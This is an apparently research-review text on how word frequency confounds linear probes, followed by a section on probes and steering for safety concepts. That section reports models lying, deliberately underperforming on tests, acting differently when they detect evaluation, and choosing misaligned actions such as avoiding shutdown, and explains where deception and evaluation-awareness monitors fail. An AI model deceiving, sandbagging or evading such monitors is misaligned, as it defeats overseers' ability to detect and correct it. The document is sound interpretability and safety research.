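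Anisotropy remains common in models that turn whole texts into vectors for search. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) reports average cosine similarities between single tokens ranging from 0.26 for a model based on Qwen2 7B to 0.81 for instructor-large.

### Does anisotropy do any harm?

A high average cosine need not matter, as the search models show. A search only has to score the best match above the others, and raising every score by the same amount doesn't change their order.

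An uneven spread can still distort comparisons when the baseline differs between words. In 2019, Nils Reimers and Iryna Gurevych reported that averages of BERT's hidden states did worse than averages of much simpler word vectors on most tests of how similar two sentences are in meaning. Li and colleagues followed up by training an invertible network to spread BERT's sentence vectors evenly, without changing BERT. Agreement with human judgements rose by about 8 points on average, so BERT's vectors already contained information about meaning that cosine similarity had only partly reflected.

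A more even spread helps next-token prediction much less. In a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens, Coupled Adam nearly doubled the partition-function ratio, from 0.34 to 0.65, compared with ordinary Adam. The loss barely changed (2.131 to 2.129), and average accuracy on standard tests rose only from 49.0 to 49.2 percent. With a quarter of the training data, loss and accuracy were both slightly worse than with ordinary Adam. But in the 210-billion-token run, the correlation between the embeddings' cosines and human ratings of word similarity rose from 0.54 to 0.67. The network can evidently predict tokens about as well when its embeddings share an offset, although the offset makes them harder for researchers to compare.

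Spreading embeddings too evenly could be a disadvantage, because a model that classifies texts benefits from placing similar ones close together. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025), the embeddings of the Llama versions that did best on tests of word meaning still became more anisotropic in deeper layers.

### A frequency axis is not a concept's direction

A frequency axis orders tokens by how common they are, regardless of meaning. "The" and "and" lie towards one end, and "ocelot" and "sextant" towards the other. A direction for royalty should put "queen" and "duchess" on the same side, although one is much rarer. More text about duchesses would move "duchess" along the frequency axis. Merullo and colleagues use causality scores to address the separate question of whether it would also make the model represent royalty more linearly.

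Frequency and meaning can interfere with each other in embedding space. Suppose that one coordinate of each word's vector is the base-ten logarithm of its count, and that "king" has a value of 5, "man" and "woman" 6, and "queen" 4. Then king − man + woman gives 5 on this coordinate instead of 4, so the analogy misses "queen" even if gender and royalty are perfectly linear. Deleting the coordinate, as in Mu and Viswanath's method, would fix this, but it would also delete any meaning that varies with frequency.

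A mean shared by all words doesn't cause this problem for the linear maps in this literature. If we add the same vector m to every subject's hidden state, the map Ws + b gives the same results once we replace b with b − Wm, so a high average cosine isn't evidence against linear representations. The part that varies with frequency is harder to correct for because a constant can't absorb it. If most of the words for a concept are rare, the average difference between those words and others will point partly along the frequency axis, and a probe may learn to detect rarity instead of the concept.

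## How can word frequency mislead a probe?

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to classify whether a word names something edible. Of the 100 edible words in the dataset, 80 are common, like "bread", and 20 are rare, like "salsify". Of the 100 inedible words, 20 are common, like "chair", and 80 are rare, like "astrolabe". A probe that labels every common word "edible" and every rare word "inedible" gets 80 words right in each group, so it scores 80 percent without any information about food. The same probe would score 50 percent on a frequency-matched set, where half the words in each group are common, and 20 percent on a set with the original proportions reversed.

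Many models make it easy for a probe to use word frequency as a shortcut, because their vectors vary with frequency along a few strong directions. Frequency can also mislead a researcher when the probe doesn't use this shortcut. The probe can memorize individual words, and a few very common ones can account for much of its score. It may also detect the right concept but fail on rare words because the model represents them badly, and a high average score then hides the failure.

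### A failed probe does not mean a missing concept

A score of 50 percent on the matched set shows that this probe doesn't detect edibility, but the model's hidden states may still represent it. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers. The first is 0.5 for edible words and −0.5 for inedible ones, and the second is 1 for common words and −1 for rare ones. A simple method called mass-mean probing uses the difference between the average hidden states of edible and inedible words as the probe's weights. If the averages are (0.5, 0.6) and (−0.5, −0.6), the weights are (1, 1.2). "Salsify", at (0.5, −1), scores 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7, so the probe classifies it as inedible.

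This probe's answers depend only on frequency, although the first number alone would classify every word correctly. If the researcher trains the probe on matched words instead, its weights become (1, 0) and it makes no mistakes. A probe trained to minimize its errors would learn to use the first number even from the unmatched data, but with noisy hidden states it would usually rely on both numbers. Balancing the training data as well as the test data is therefore worthwhile.

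It isn't always possible to balance word frequency. *MORFES* (2026), a test of Greek inflection, uses mostly rare words so that a model can't succeed by recalling forms it saw often in training. It still had to include some very common verbs, such as those for "be" and "have", because a language's most irregular verbs are also among its most frequent. Invented words would rule out memorization, but language models sometimes respond to them with the inflected form of a common real word.

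### When a probe memorizes words

A probe for parts of speech can learn that "walk" is a verb without using the word's role in the sentence, as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorizing. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same in every sentence, and trained a second probe on these labels. A probe can succeed at this control task only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

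Hewitt and Liang tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model. A multilayer probe is a small neural network that makes predictions from the model's hidden state.

| Probe | Accuracy on real labels | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Multilayer, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

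The accuracies on the real task are almost identical, but the large multilayer probe could have reached its score mostly by memorizing. Selectivity can also reverse the ranking of two layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify the word itself more easily from the first layer.

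*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble real language, because a word like "love" must always be a noun or always a verb, which makes memorization the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. Its probe, which steers the language model itself with a learned prompt, scored 74 percent on random labels. That would make it the least selective probe in the study, although another test in the study suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be encoded using the hidden states. Labels that a probe has to memorize one by one take more bits, and the comparison is useful without tuning the probe.

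More fundamentally, selectivity doesn't show whether a probe relies on word frequency. The control task's random labels are unrelated to how common a word is, so the probe that scored 80 percent on edible words by using frequency would score about 50 percent on the control task. Its selectivity would be about 30 points, higher than that of Hewitt and Liang's linear probe. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property, which would be wrong here.

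A control task can detect the shortcut if its labels preserve the link with frequency. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for a different shortcut. Its probes predict whether a hidden state taken from a model's written reasoning will help when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well using only a state's position. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes beat their controls, so they were using more than position.

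The same method would work for frequency. If a researcher shuffles the "edible" labels among the common words, and separately among the rare ones, 80 percent of the common words are still labeled "edible". A control probe can then score 80 percent by reading frequency, so the selectivity of the frequency-only probe falls to zero.

Testing a probe on words that were not in its training set prevents it from succeeding by memorization, but the probe can still rely on word frequency, because a direction that encodes frequency works for new words too.

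### Probing a network that has learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper describes a similar result for BERT with random weights, where a probe predicted the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences better than chance. An untrained network still gives each word its own vector, so a probe can learn to associate "awful" with negative sentiment. The paper therefore recommends comparing a probe's results on a trained model with its results on an untrained one, rather than with chance.

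Untrained models can score high. In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), a method for finding readable features scored 0.68 on an untrained Mistral 7B and 0.84 on the trained model, where 0.5 is chance. Dubey, Bouadi and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Synthetic Relational Data Teach Models to Use Relations?*, found an even smaller difference between untrained and trained models when the training data came from databases. They probed for properties such as which table a cell came from and how many links its row had. Probes scored at or near the maximum on an untrained model, and training added less than 0.014. In two of the four trained models, the score was lower than in the untrained model.

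Dubey and colleagues explain that each layer of such a network adds to its input instead of replacing it, so information in the input stays readable even if the network never uses it. They suggest probing for information that a cell's own input doesn't contain, such as the values in linked rows. The layers of language models also add to their input, so the same caution applies to probes for properties of single words.

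An untrained network is a poor baseline for detecting whether a probe relies on word frequency instead of the concept, because models learn a direction that encodes frequency during training. A probe that uses only frequency would do much better on new words in the trained model than in the untrained one, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the model had learned the concept.

A checkpoint from very early in training might work better as a control for word frequency. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (Momen and Zarrieß, 2026) measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a word in its context. After 128 training steps, surprisal in the smallest Pythia model had a correlation of 0.95 with the negative logarithm of each word's frequency in the training data. By the end of training, the correlation had fallen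 to about 0.6. At 128 steps, the model had evidently learned how common words are but not much about context. If a probe scores as well on that checkpoint as on the finished model, it may be detecting little more than word frequency.

Momen and Zarrieß also show that frequency can make a measure look better than it is. They compared surprisal with human novelty ratings for 15,155 metaphorical words. The correlation peaked at 0.62 after the same 128 steps, then fell to 0.45. Word frequency alone had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.66 with the ratings. Surprisal therefore seemed to predict novelty best when it was closest to a measure of frequency.

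### Separating grammar from probability

Language models usually give grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones, so a probe for grammar could be detecting probability instead, which depends partly on word frequency. Li and Kim (2026) tested this in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* by training probes on data in which the ungrammatical sentences had the higher probability.

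They studied 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. For each sentence, they took the final-layer hidden state at the closing punctuation mark and subtracted the average state for that mark, so the choice of mark couldn't help the probe. They trained mass-mean probes on grammatical sentences from the least probable 20 percent and ungrammatical sentences from the most probable 20 percent. A probe that relied on probability would learn to label improbable sentences grammatical, and its accuracy on ordinary test sentences should fall to chance or below.

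Accuracy fell by no more than 3.19 percentage points in any model, and in one it rose by 6.12 points. When the researchers instead strengthened the usual link between grammaticality and probability, by choosing probable grammatical sentences and improbable ungrammatical ones, accuracy changed by between −2.61 and +1.53 points. Except in the smallest models, a probe that worked with ordinary training data nearly always worked with the reversed data too.

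This is strong evidence that the probes don't depend on probability, though their accuracy was modest to begin with. In the five models with the clearest results, successful probes averaged 66.6 percent accuracy on English sentences, so a loss of 3.19 points would be about a fifth of their lead over guessing. Li and Kim also balanced the probability of whole sentences, which depends on length and plausibility as well as word frequency, but they didn't balance word frequency separately.

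Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion with a different training set. They made ungrammatical versions of 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. The insertions could have given their probes a frequency cue, since the added words in the paper's examples include rare ones such as "Democratization" and "Krenz". But the probes also worked on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar and share most of their words. The probes were better than the model's own probabilities at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones and worse at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, a pattern that a frequency cue is unlikely to produce.

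### Subtracting the frequency direction

When a researcher can't balance the data, another option is to remove frequency from the probe. If θ is the probe's weights and φ is the average difference between the hidden states of common and rare words, the corrected weights are

θ′ = θ − [(θ · φ)/(φ · φ)] φ.

The corrected probe gives common and rare words the same average score on the data used to calculate φ. In the edible-words example, θ is (1, 1.2). If we calculate φ from matched words, φ is (0, 2) and θ′ is (1, 0), which classifies every word correctly. If we calculate it from the original, unbalanced words, φ is (0.6, 2) because the common words are mostly edible. Then θ′ is about (0.59, −0.18), which slightly favours rare words. If all the edible words were common and all the inedible ones rare, φ would equal θ and θ′ would be zero.

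Li and Kim used this kind of subtraction to separate grammar from other properties of a sentence, such as plausibility and truth. Removing the directions for those properties hardly affected the accuracy of their grammar probes. Removing the average direction of 26 other grammar probes reduced accuracy to chance, which confirmed that the method can erase a signal. So if accuracy drops after a researcher subtracts frequency, the subtraction may have removed part of the concept too.

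### Averages that hide rare words

Even a probe that detects the right concept can fail on rare words. If it correctly classifies 95 percent of 900 common examples and 55 percent of 100 rare ones, its overall accuracy is still 91 percent. Reporting accuracy separately for each frequency band would reveal the weakness on rare words.

White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, varied word frequency in a test of language models' judgements of grammar. They rebuilt all 67 parts of BLiMP with common, rare and very rare words, making 1,000 sentence pairs for each part at each frequency level. The very rare words appear about 16 to 160 times per billion words of English. One pair tests whether a model prefers "The jockeys antagonize this reformist" to the same sentence with "these" instead of "this".

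Seven models without chat training gave the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points less often with very rare words than with common ones. These figures are averages, and the changes were much larger in particular constructions. The table gives results from a second method, which asked six of the models whether each sentence was acceptable and compared the probabilities of "Yes".

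| Construction | Accuracy with common words | Change with very rare words |
|---|---|---|
| Which noun "himself" or "herself" refers to | 90.5% | −17.9 |
| Verbs that can be passive | 91.4% | −15.1 |
| Verbs that can omit their object | 87.0% | −14.4 |
| Gender of "himself" or "herself" | 97.9% | −8.5 |
| Verb agreement with a distracting noun nearby | 82.3% | +5.0 |

The largest drops came where the right answer depends on how a particular word is used. To reject "Splicers weren't flounced", for example, a model must have learned that "flounce" doesn't normally take an object. Agreement depends mainly on visible endings, and rare words sometimes made it easier, perhaps because they have fewer misleading associations.

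Some of the sentences were also hard for people. White and Arase had three native speakers judge 720 pairs, mostly from constructions on which the models did worse with rare words. In those constructions, the speakers answered "cannot decide" 16 percent of the time with common words and 33 percent of the time with very rare ones. When the researchers kept only the pairs that at least two people had judged as intended, the models' drop with rare words shrank from 6.7 to 4.2 points. The drop also depends on the scoring method. For verbs that can omit their object, it was only 1.6 points when the researchers compared the probabilities of the sentences themselves.

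White and Arase tested the models' outputs, not their hidden states, so their results don't show whether a linear probe would fail on the same constructions. Testing a probe this way would take a lot of data. With 50 examples in a frequency band and accuracy near 50 percent, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, enough to hide a moderate decline in accuracy.

A probe can be less accurate on names that often appear together than on names that rarely do. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) tested methods for detecting a model's false answers and grouped the questions by how often the names in the question and the answer appear together. Every method got steadily worse as this count rose, and most were barely better than guessing in the highest group. Strong associations made the models more confident in their wrong answers, so the errors were harder to detect.

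### When frequency is the cause

Researchers use all of these remedies to remove frequency as a confounder. When the goal is to learn how frequency affects a representation, controlling for it can remove the effect they want to measure.

People seem to store very common phrases such as "pick up" as single units, and are slower to notice the word "up" inside them. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (Houghton, Zhou and Pluth, 2026) tests whether models do something similar. The researchers trained a linear probe to distinguish the preposition "up" from other words in the same sentences, then applied it to "up" in thousands of verb+up phrases.

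In OLMo 3 7B, the probe's average score for these phrases was 8.25 log-odds. The score fell by 1.00 for each standard deviation increase in phrase frequency and by 2.72 for each standard deviation increase in predictability, which is how likely "up" is to follow the verb. Three smaller models trained on about 150 million tokens showed weaker effects in the same direction, as did the part of Whisper, a speech-recognition model, that writes out the text. The part of Whisper that processes the sound showed no clear decrease with frequency.

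This effect appears only in the size of the score, so the probe's accuracy would not have revealed it. For a phrase one standard deviation above average on both measures, the score is about 4.5, which still gives a 99 percent probability that the word is "up".

If the researchers had compared only phrases with the same frequency and predictability, they would have found no effect of either and might have concluded that "up" is represented much the same way everywhere. It is still useful to control for other possible causes, such as the less literal meaning "up" often has in common phrases, which could also lower the score. To check this, the researchers trained another probe that also had to recognize "up" inside words such as "cup" and "puppy". Frequency lowered its scores in all four text models, but predictability had no consistent effect in the smaller ones.

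Merullo and colleagues could not have measured the effect of frequency if they had compared only relations with equal joint counts. But a probe used to study that effect should still not be able to score well just by detecting how common a word is. To prevent this, a researcher can train the probe on data where common and rare words are equally likely to be positive examples. Comparing its accuracy on common and rare words then shows whether the model represents the concept less clearly when its words are rare.

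## Are probes and steering vectors reliable for safety concepts that are rarely written about?

Developers want to use linear probes to catch a model that is lying to its user, or one that behaves well only because it believes it is being tested. People have written about lying for thousands of years, so pretraining data contains far more about it than about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If frequent mentions help produce linear structure, a probe for lying should work better than one for evaluation awareness.

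The comparison is harder than it sounds, because a safety concept can be rare in three ways:

- Pretraining text may seldom mention it.
- Researchers may have few labelled examples from which to build a probe.
- Real cases may seldom occur when people use the model.

A concept can be common in training text but rare in a model's own behavior. For example, lying is common in text, and researchers can collect examples by telling a model to lie, but a well-trained model might hardly ever lie in actual use.

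### Building a probe from a few examples

A shortage of labelled examples is probably the easiest of these problems to reduce. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes for spam and dishonesty on one to ten positive examples. Negative examples are usually plentiful, so they compared probes trained on all the negatives with probes trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives. The extra negatives raised the AUC by about 0.05 on both tasks. (AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) With 50 to 150 positive examples, the extra negatives made little difference.

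Having another model write new positive examples helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Writing ten or twenty times as many made performance worse, apparently because the probes began to learn the style of the generated text. Probes on larger models tended to need fewer examples.

Steering vectors can also work with little data. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reports that steering towards concepts such as joy and evil remained effective with ten positive and ten negative examples. Vectors computed from so few examples may not be very stable, though. *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that vectors for the same behaviour varied widely when computed from 5 to 30 random examples, and became almost identical with 200 or more.

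Spam, dishonesty, joy and evil are common subjects in pretraining text, so these results don't show whether ten examples would be enough for a concept that rarely appears there.

### One case in 10,000

Suppose a model lies in one answer out of 10,000, and a probe detects 99 percent of lies but also flags 1 percent of honest answers. A million answers will contain 100 lies and 999,900 honest answers. The probe will flag 99 of the lies and 9,999 of the honest answers, so only about 1 percent of its 10,098 alarms will be correct.

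If p is the share of answers that are lies, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

On a test set where half of the answers are lies, 99 percent of the answers the same probe flags would be lies. If only one answer in 10,000 were a lie, the probe would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 10,000 for half of its flags to be correct. Even without that improvement, it could be useful as a first filter, because it would reduce a million answers to about 10,000 for a slower check and miss only one lie in 100.

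Current probes are much less accurate than this. Most studies report the AUC, which can be high even when a probe is of little use at a low false-alarm rate. If the scores of lies and honest answers follow two bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUC of 0.95 catches half of the lies at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, and one with an AUC of 0.7 catches about 6 percent. Catching 99 percent of the lies at the same false-alarm rate requires an AUC of about 0.9995.

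This problem doesn't come from pretraining. False alarms would outnumber real cases by just as much if the concept had appeared a billion times in the pretraining data.

### Probes for lying often fail on new kinds of lie

Researchers usually train deception probes with instruction pairs. They tell the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, have it begin the same factual statement in both cases, and train the probe to tell the two cases apart. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) varied the wording of the instructions and tested the resulting probes on ten sets of answers that Gemma 2 9B had written itself. The table gives the AUC for the standard wording and for the best of 23 instruction pairs, most of them about a specific type of deception, such as bluffing or concealment.

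| Test | Standard instructions | Best specific instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Model told to lie in a game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Writing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeating an earlier lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberately doing badly on a test | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Denying a known fact under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten tests | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The figures in the right-hand column are biased upward because the researchers chose the best instructions for each test after seeing the results. When they chose one probe in advance for all the tests, the average was 0.721. Probes trained and tested on answers from the same set reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. So a probe can almost always find something in the hidden states that separates lies from honest answers, but it differs from one kind of lie to another. Some of what the probes detect may also be a difference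 in wording or topic within a single set.

Rarity in text doesn't explain which tests were hard for the standard probe. Models deliberately doing badly on tests is an unusual subject, and the probe performed close to chance at detecting it. But it did even worse at detecting when a model denied a known fact under pressure, which is a very ordinary kind of lie.

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examines what deception probes detect, using Liars' Bench, a benchmark of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open models. In the benchmark's hardest set, a model claims not to know the answer to a hazardous question, although it has been shown to know it. The benchmark's own probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUC of 0.12 on this set, meaning it usually gave honest answers higher deception scores than lies.

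Nearly all of the lies in this set are denials of knowledge, so checking whether a reply denies knowing something gives an AUC of 0.916 without reading any hidden states. To remove this cue, Al Zami and colleagues kept only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." For Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were true. They had built directions for each model by having it play honest and deceptive characters. On these identical replies, Llama's directions separated the lies from the true replies no better than random directions did.

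They then built a direction for knowledge, rather than deception, by comparing questions the model can answer with questions nobody can answer, each followed by the same denial. This direction separated lies from identical honest denials clearly in two models and narrowly in a third, but failed in the fourth. Evidently, it can be easier to detect a false denial by testing whether the model knows the answer than by using a general direction for lying.

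When each of the six detectors was set to flag 1 percent of honest answers, the best result on any model was catching 47 percent of the lies. If one answer in 10,000 were a lie, fewer than one in 200 of the best detector's alarms would be correct.

Probes for harmful requests, another common subject, have a similar weakness. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes trained to recognize harmful prompts also flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A probe may therefore be unreliable even when the concept appears often in pretraining text.

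### Recognizing a test, or recognizing its format?

Probes for evaluation awareness have an extra problem because researchers can label a prompt as a test or a real request, but can't directly label what the model believes about it. A probe may therefore detect what tests look like, whether or not the model has concluded that it is being tested.

Early work trained probes on pairs of short texts that contrast the two situations. In one pair from *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), the model is asked whether it is aware of being evaluated, and it answers yes in one text and no in the other. The paper trained 480 probes, one for each combination of layer and dataset, across 80 layers and six datasets, and kept the best probe from each dataset. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied much the same method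 to models of different sizes.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tested directions for evaluation awareness in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built each direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the model was talking to a real user or to an AI evaluator. They used it to separate real conversations from questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark. In every model, at least one layer gave an AUC above 0.7, but some layers did worse than guessing.

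The probe's score was almost unrelated to what a model wrote about a particular prompt. Its correlation with a judge's rating of the output never exceeded 0.19, and at least 93.9 percent of each model's outputs showed no sign of evaluation awareness. Steering hidden states towards the evaluation side did raise the judge's average rating in three of the four models tested, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The direction therefore has some connection with talk about evaluation, which isn't surprising because half of the prompts used to build it mention an evaluator.

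*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separates a prompt's format from its purpose. Devbunova trained one probe on Llama 3.1 8B in the usual way, with benchmark questions labeled as tests and casual chats labeled as real use. A second probe's training data also included user requests rewritten as benchmark questions and test items written as casual conversation. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test.

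| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four types |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test items in casual language | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Casual user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe evidently detected only format. The second did much better, but it may have learned to recognize the collection of dialogues that all of the casual test items came from, since it had trained on other items from that collection. Neither probe classified any prompt from AdvBench or HarmBench, two standard safety benchmarks, as a test.

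*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) suggests that the difficulty goes beyond format. It uses a "model organism", a model that researchers have deliberately given a behaviour to study. The study tested ten probes on predicting when the model would produce a marker. The best had a median AUC of 0.661 across four benchmarks, and its results on two of them were compatible with guessing. Four directions built from contrasting texts had median AUCs of 0.45 to 0.56. One of these reached 0.931 on a single benchmark, so testing it only there would have been misleading.

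Overall, probes for evaluation awareness look somewhat worse than probes for lying. But lying has better labels, larger benchmarks and many more studies, so we can't attribute the difference to pretraining frequency.

### Why rare concepts might have weaker directions

The argument for expecting a problem has three premises:

1. Pretraining text seldom covers the concept.
2. A concept with little coverage gets a direction that is weak, noisy or tangled up with other directions.
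3. Probes and steering vectors work badly when a direction has these faults.

Nobody has measured whether evaluation awareness is rare in training data. AI itself is not a rare subject. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) searched a web corpus for discussion of AI and for hostile non-human characters such as HAL 9000, and their search terms flagged 9.3 percent of the data. Probably only a small part of that describes a model that behaves differently when it is tested. Heidari and colleagues trace the term "evaluation awareness" to a 2025 paper, so a search for the phrase would find almost nothing in older training data. But that search would also miss stories that describe similar behavior without using the term, such as one about a pupil who behaves only while the teacher is watching.

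The second premise extrapolates from evidence about other kinds of concept, such as Merullo and colleagues' joint-count thresholds for factual relations and the finding that toxicity is easier to steer after training on 4chan text. We can't tell from either result how many mentions an abstract idea such as evaluation awareness would need to be represented linearly.

The evidence for the third premise is better, and comes mostly from research on steering.

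### What predicts whether steering works

Braun and colleagues tested steering vectors for 36 behaviours and attitudes in Llama 2 7B Chat. For each one, they recorded the model's hidden state on multiple-choice questions, once with the answer that matches the behaviour and once with the answer that doesn't, and averaged the differences to get the steering vector. Adding the vector made the matching answer more likely on average, but less likely for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3 to 50 percent depending on the behaviour.

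Steering worked best for behaviours whose individual differences pointed in similar directions. For example, the differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) average to a steering vector of (1, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with it. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) average to the same steering vector, but each has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with it, so the vector describes neither example well.

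The other good predictor was how far apart the two groups of hidden states were along the steering vector, relative to the spread within each group. When the groups overlapped, steering was weaker and more often had the opposite of the intended effect.

Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), extends this work and reaches the same conclusions. It suggests that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how a model represents a behaviour. The thesis used the same model and the same 36 datasets, so it isn't an independent test of the original finding.

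*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) found a training-free way to predict how well steering works. At each layer, Billa used the model's own final step to convert the hidden state directly into token scores, and measured how often the correct answer scored highest. Billa then compared the highest rate at any layer with how much steering could raise the probability of a chosen answer. Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 in all five models.

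Part of the correlation comes from concepts that score close to zero on both measures. Without them, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the models and at least 0.84 in the other three. The method also covers only single-token answers, such as the name of a continent. It would need changes to apply to a behaviour like deception, which can take many forms.

Billa also found that a good probe doesn't guarantee good steering. A trained probe was more than 93 percent accurate at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, yet steering at the early layers had no effect. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) advises against reusing a probe's direction for steering without testing it first, and *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that being able to detect deception doesn't mean being able to control it. A rare concept could therefore be hard to steer even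 if a probe detects it easily.

These studies support a link between a clear direction and successful steering, but none measured how often its concepts appear in pretraining data, so they can't show whether frequency makes a direction clear. One of Billa's results gives a reason to look at the data. How readable a concept was in Gemma predicted how well it could be steered in Qwen and Llama, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.88. Different companies trained these models on largely similar kinds of text, so something in the text may make the same concepts easy or hard for all of them. That could be how often the concepts appear or how simple they are.

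### Built from common concepts, or learned later

A model might represent a rare concept well by combining common ones. For example, ordinary text often mentions exams, inspections, pretence and suspicion, which together cover most of what evaluation awareness means. These related concepts could help give evaluation awareness a direction, much as seasonal words help place the months in word embeddings.

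If a model represents a rare concept by combining common ones, the concept will have a usable direction, but that direction will overlap with the directions of its parts. A probe might then fire on any exam question, much as Devbunova observed. Probes could therefore still raise false alarms, which matter most when real cases are rare.

Models also learn after pretraining. Heidari and colleagues studied OLMo 3, which has public checkpoints from every stage of training. They found that the base model could already separate tests from conversations to some extent. The first stage of fine-tuning, on example answers, improved the separation and changed the direction that represents it. The cosine similarity between the new direction and the base model's was 0.72 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 in the 32-billion-parameter one. Later stages hardly changed the direction, with similarities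 of at least 0.998.

Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, found that the fine-tuning data is a likely reason the model says it might be facing a test. At the end of pretraining, the 32-billion-parameter model mentioned this possibility in about 1.2 percent of its written reasoning. The example answers for fine-tuning came from another model, DeepSeek-R1, which raised the possibility in 21 percent of its answers to 6,735 safety-related prompts, or about 1,400 times. The next stage used answers that mentioned tests less often, and OLMo 3 then mentioned them less often too. Reinforcement learning raised the rate again.

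A count based only on pretraining data would miss those 1,400 examples. They also come late in training and in the model's role as an assistant, so each one may have more influence than a passing mention on a web page. For evaluation awareness, counting examples in the fine-tuning data may therefore be more important than counting them in the pretraining data.

### Removing or adding text

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested the effect of rarity directly by training models with up to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text from which they had removed medical content. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The largest models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Yet a linear probe could still distinguish medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as in a model trained on the unfiltered text, and this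 difference between filtered and unfiltered models shrank as the models grew.

The probes could still detect the broad category, but they struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease within it. This fits Nava and Wyart's theory of hierarchies, which predicts that broad groups produce stronger patterns than fine ones.

Rathi and Radford offer a simpler explanation: the models may be separating tokens they had trained on from tokens they hadn't. In that case, the probe detects unfamiliar tokens, largely regardless of whether they are medical. A good test would be to remove a second subject, such as law, from the training data and see whether the probe can tell legal tokens from medical ones. This matters for safety because a probe that detects unfamiliar text might flag a dangerous question about viruses, but it would also flag a harmless question about any other subject the developers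 had removed.

Toxicity behaves differently because a model trained without toxic text still reads most of the same words in harmless sentences, so it can't recognize toxicity by unfamiliar tokens. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing text from pretraining data works well against dangerous scientific knowledge but not against toxicity or compliance with harmful requests, and this overlap in vocabulary may be why. Evaluation awareness is more like toxicity, because "test", "user" and "pretend" are ordinary words, so a model would have to learn the concept from how people combine them.

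Tice and colleagues trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models, varying the amount of text about AI in their training data. They asked each model what an AI assistant would do in situations where misbehaving would be useful, for example to avoid being shut down.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
| About 1% added text on misaligned AI | 51% |
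| About 1% added text on well-behaved AI | 9% |

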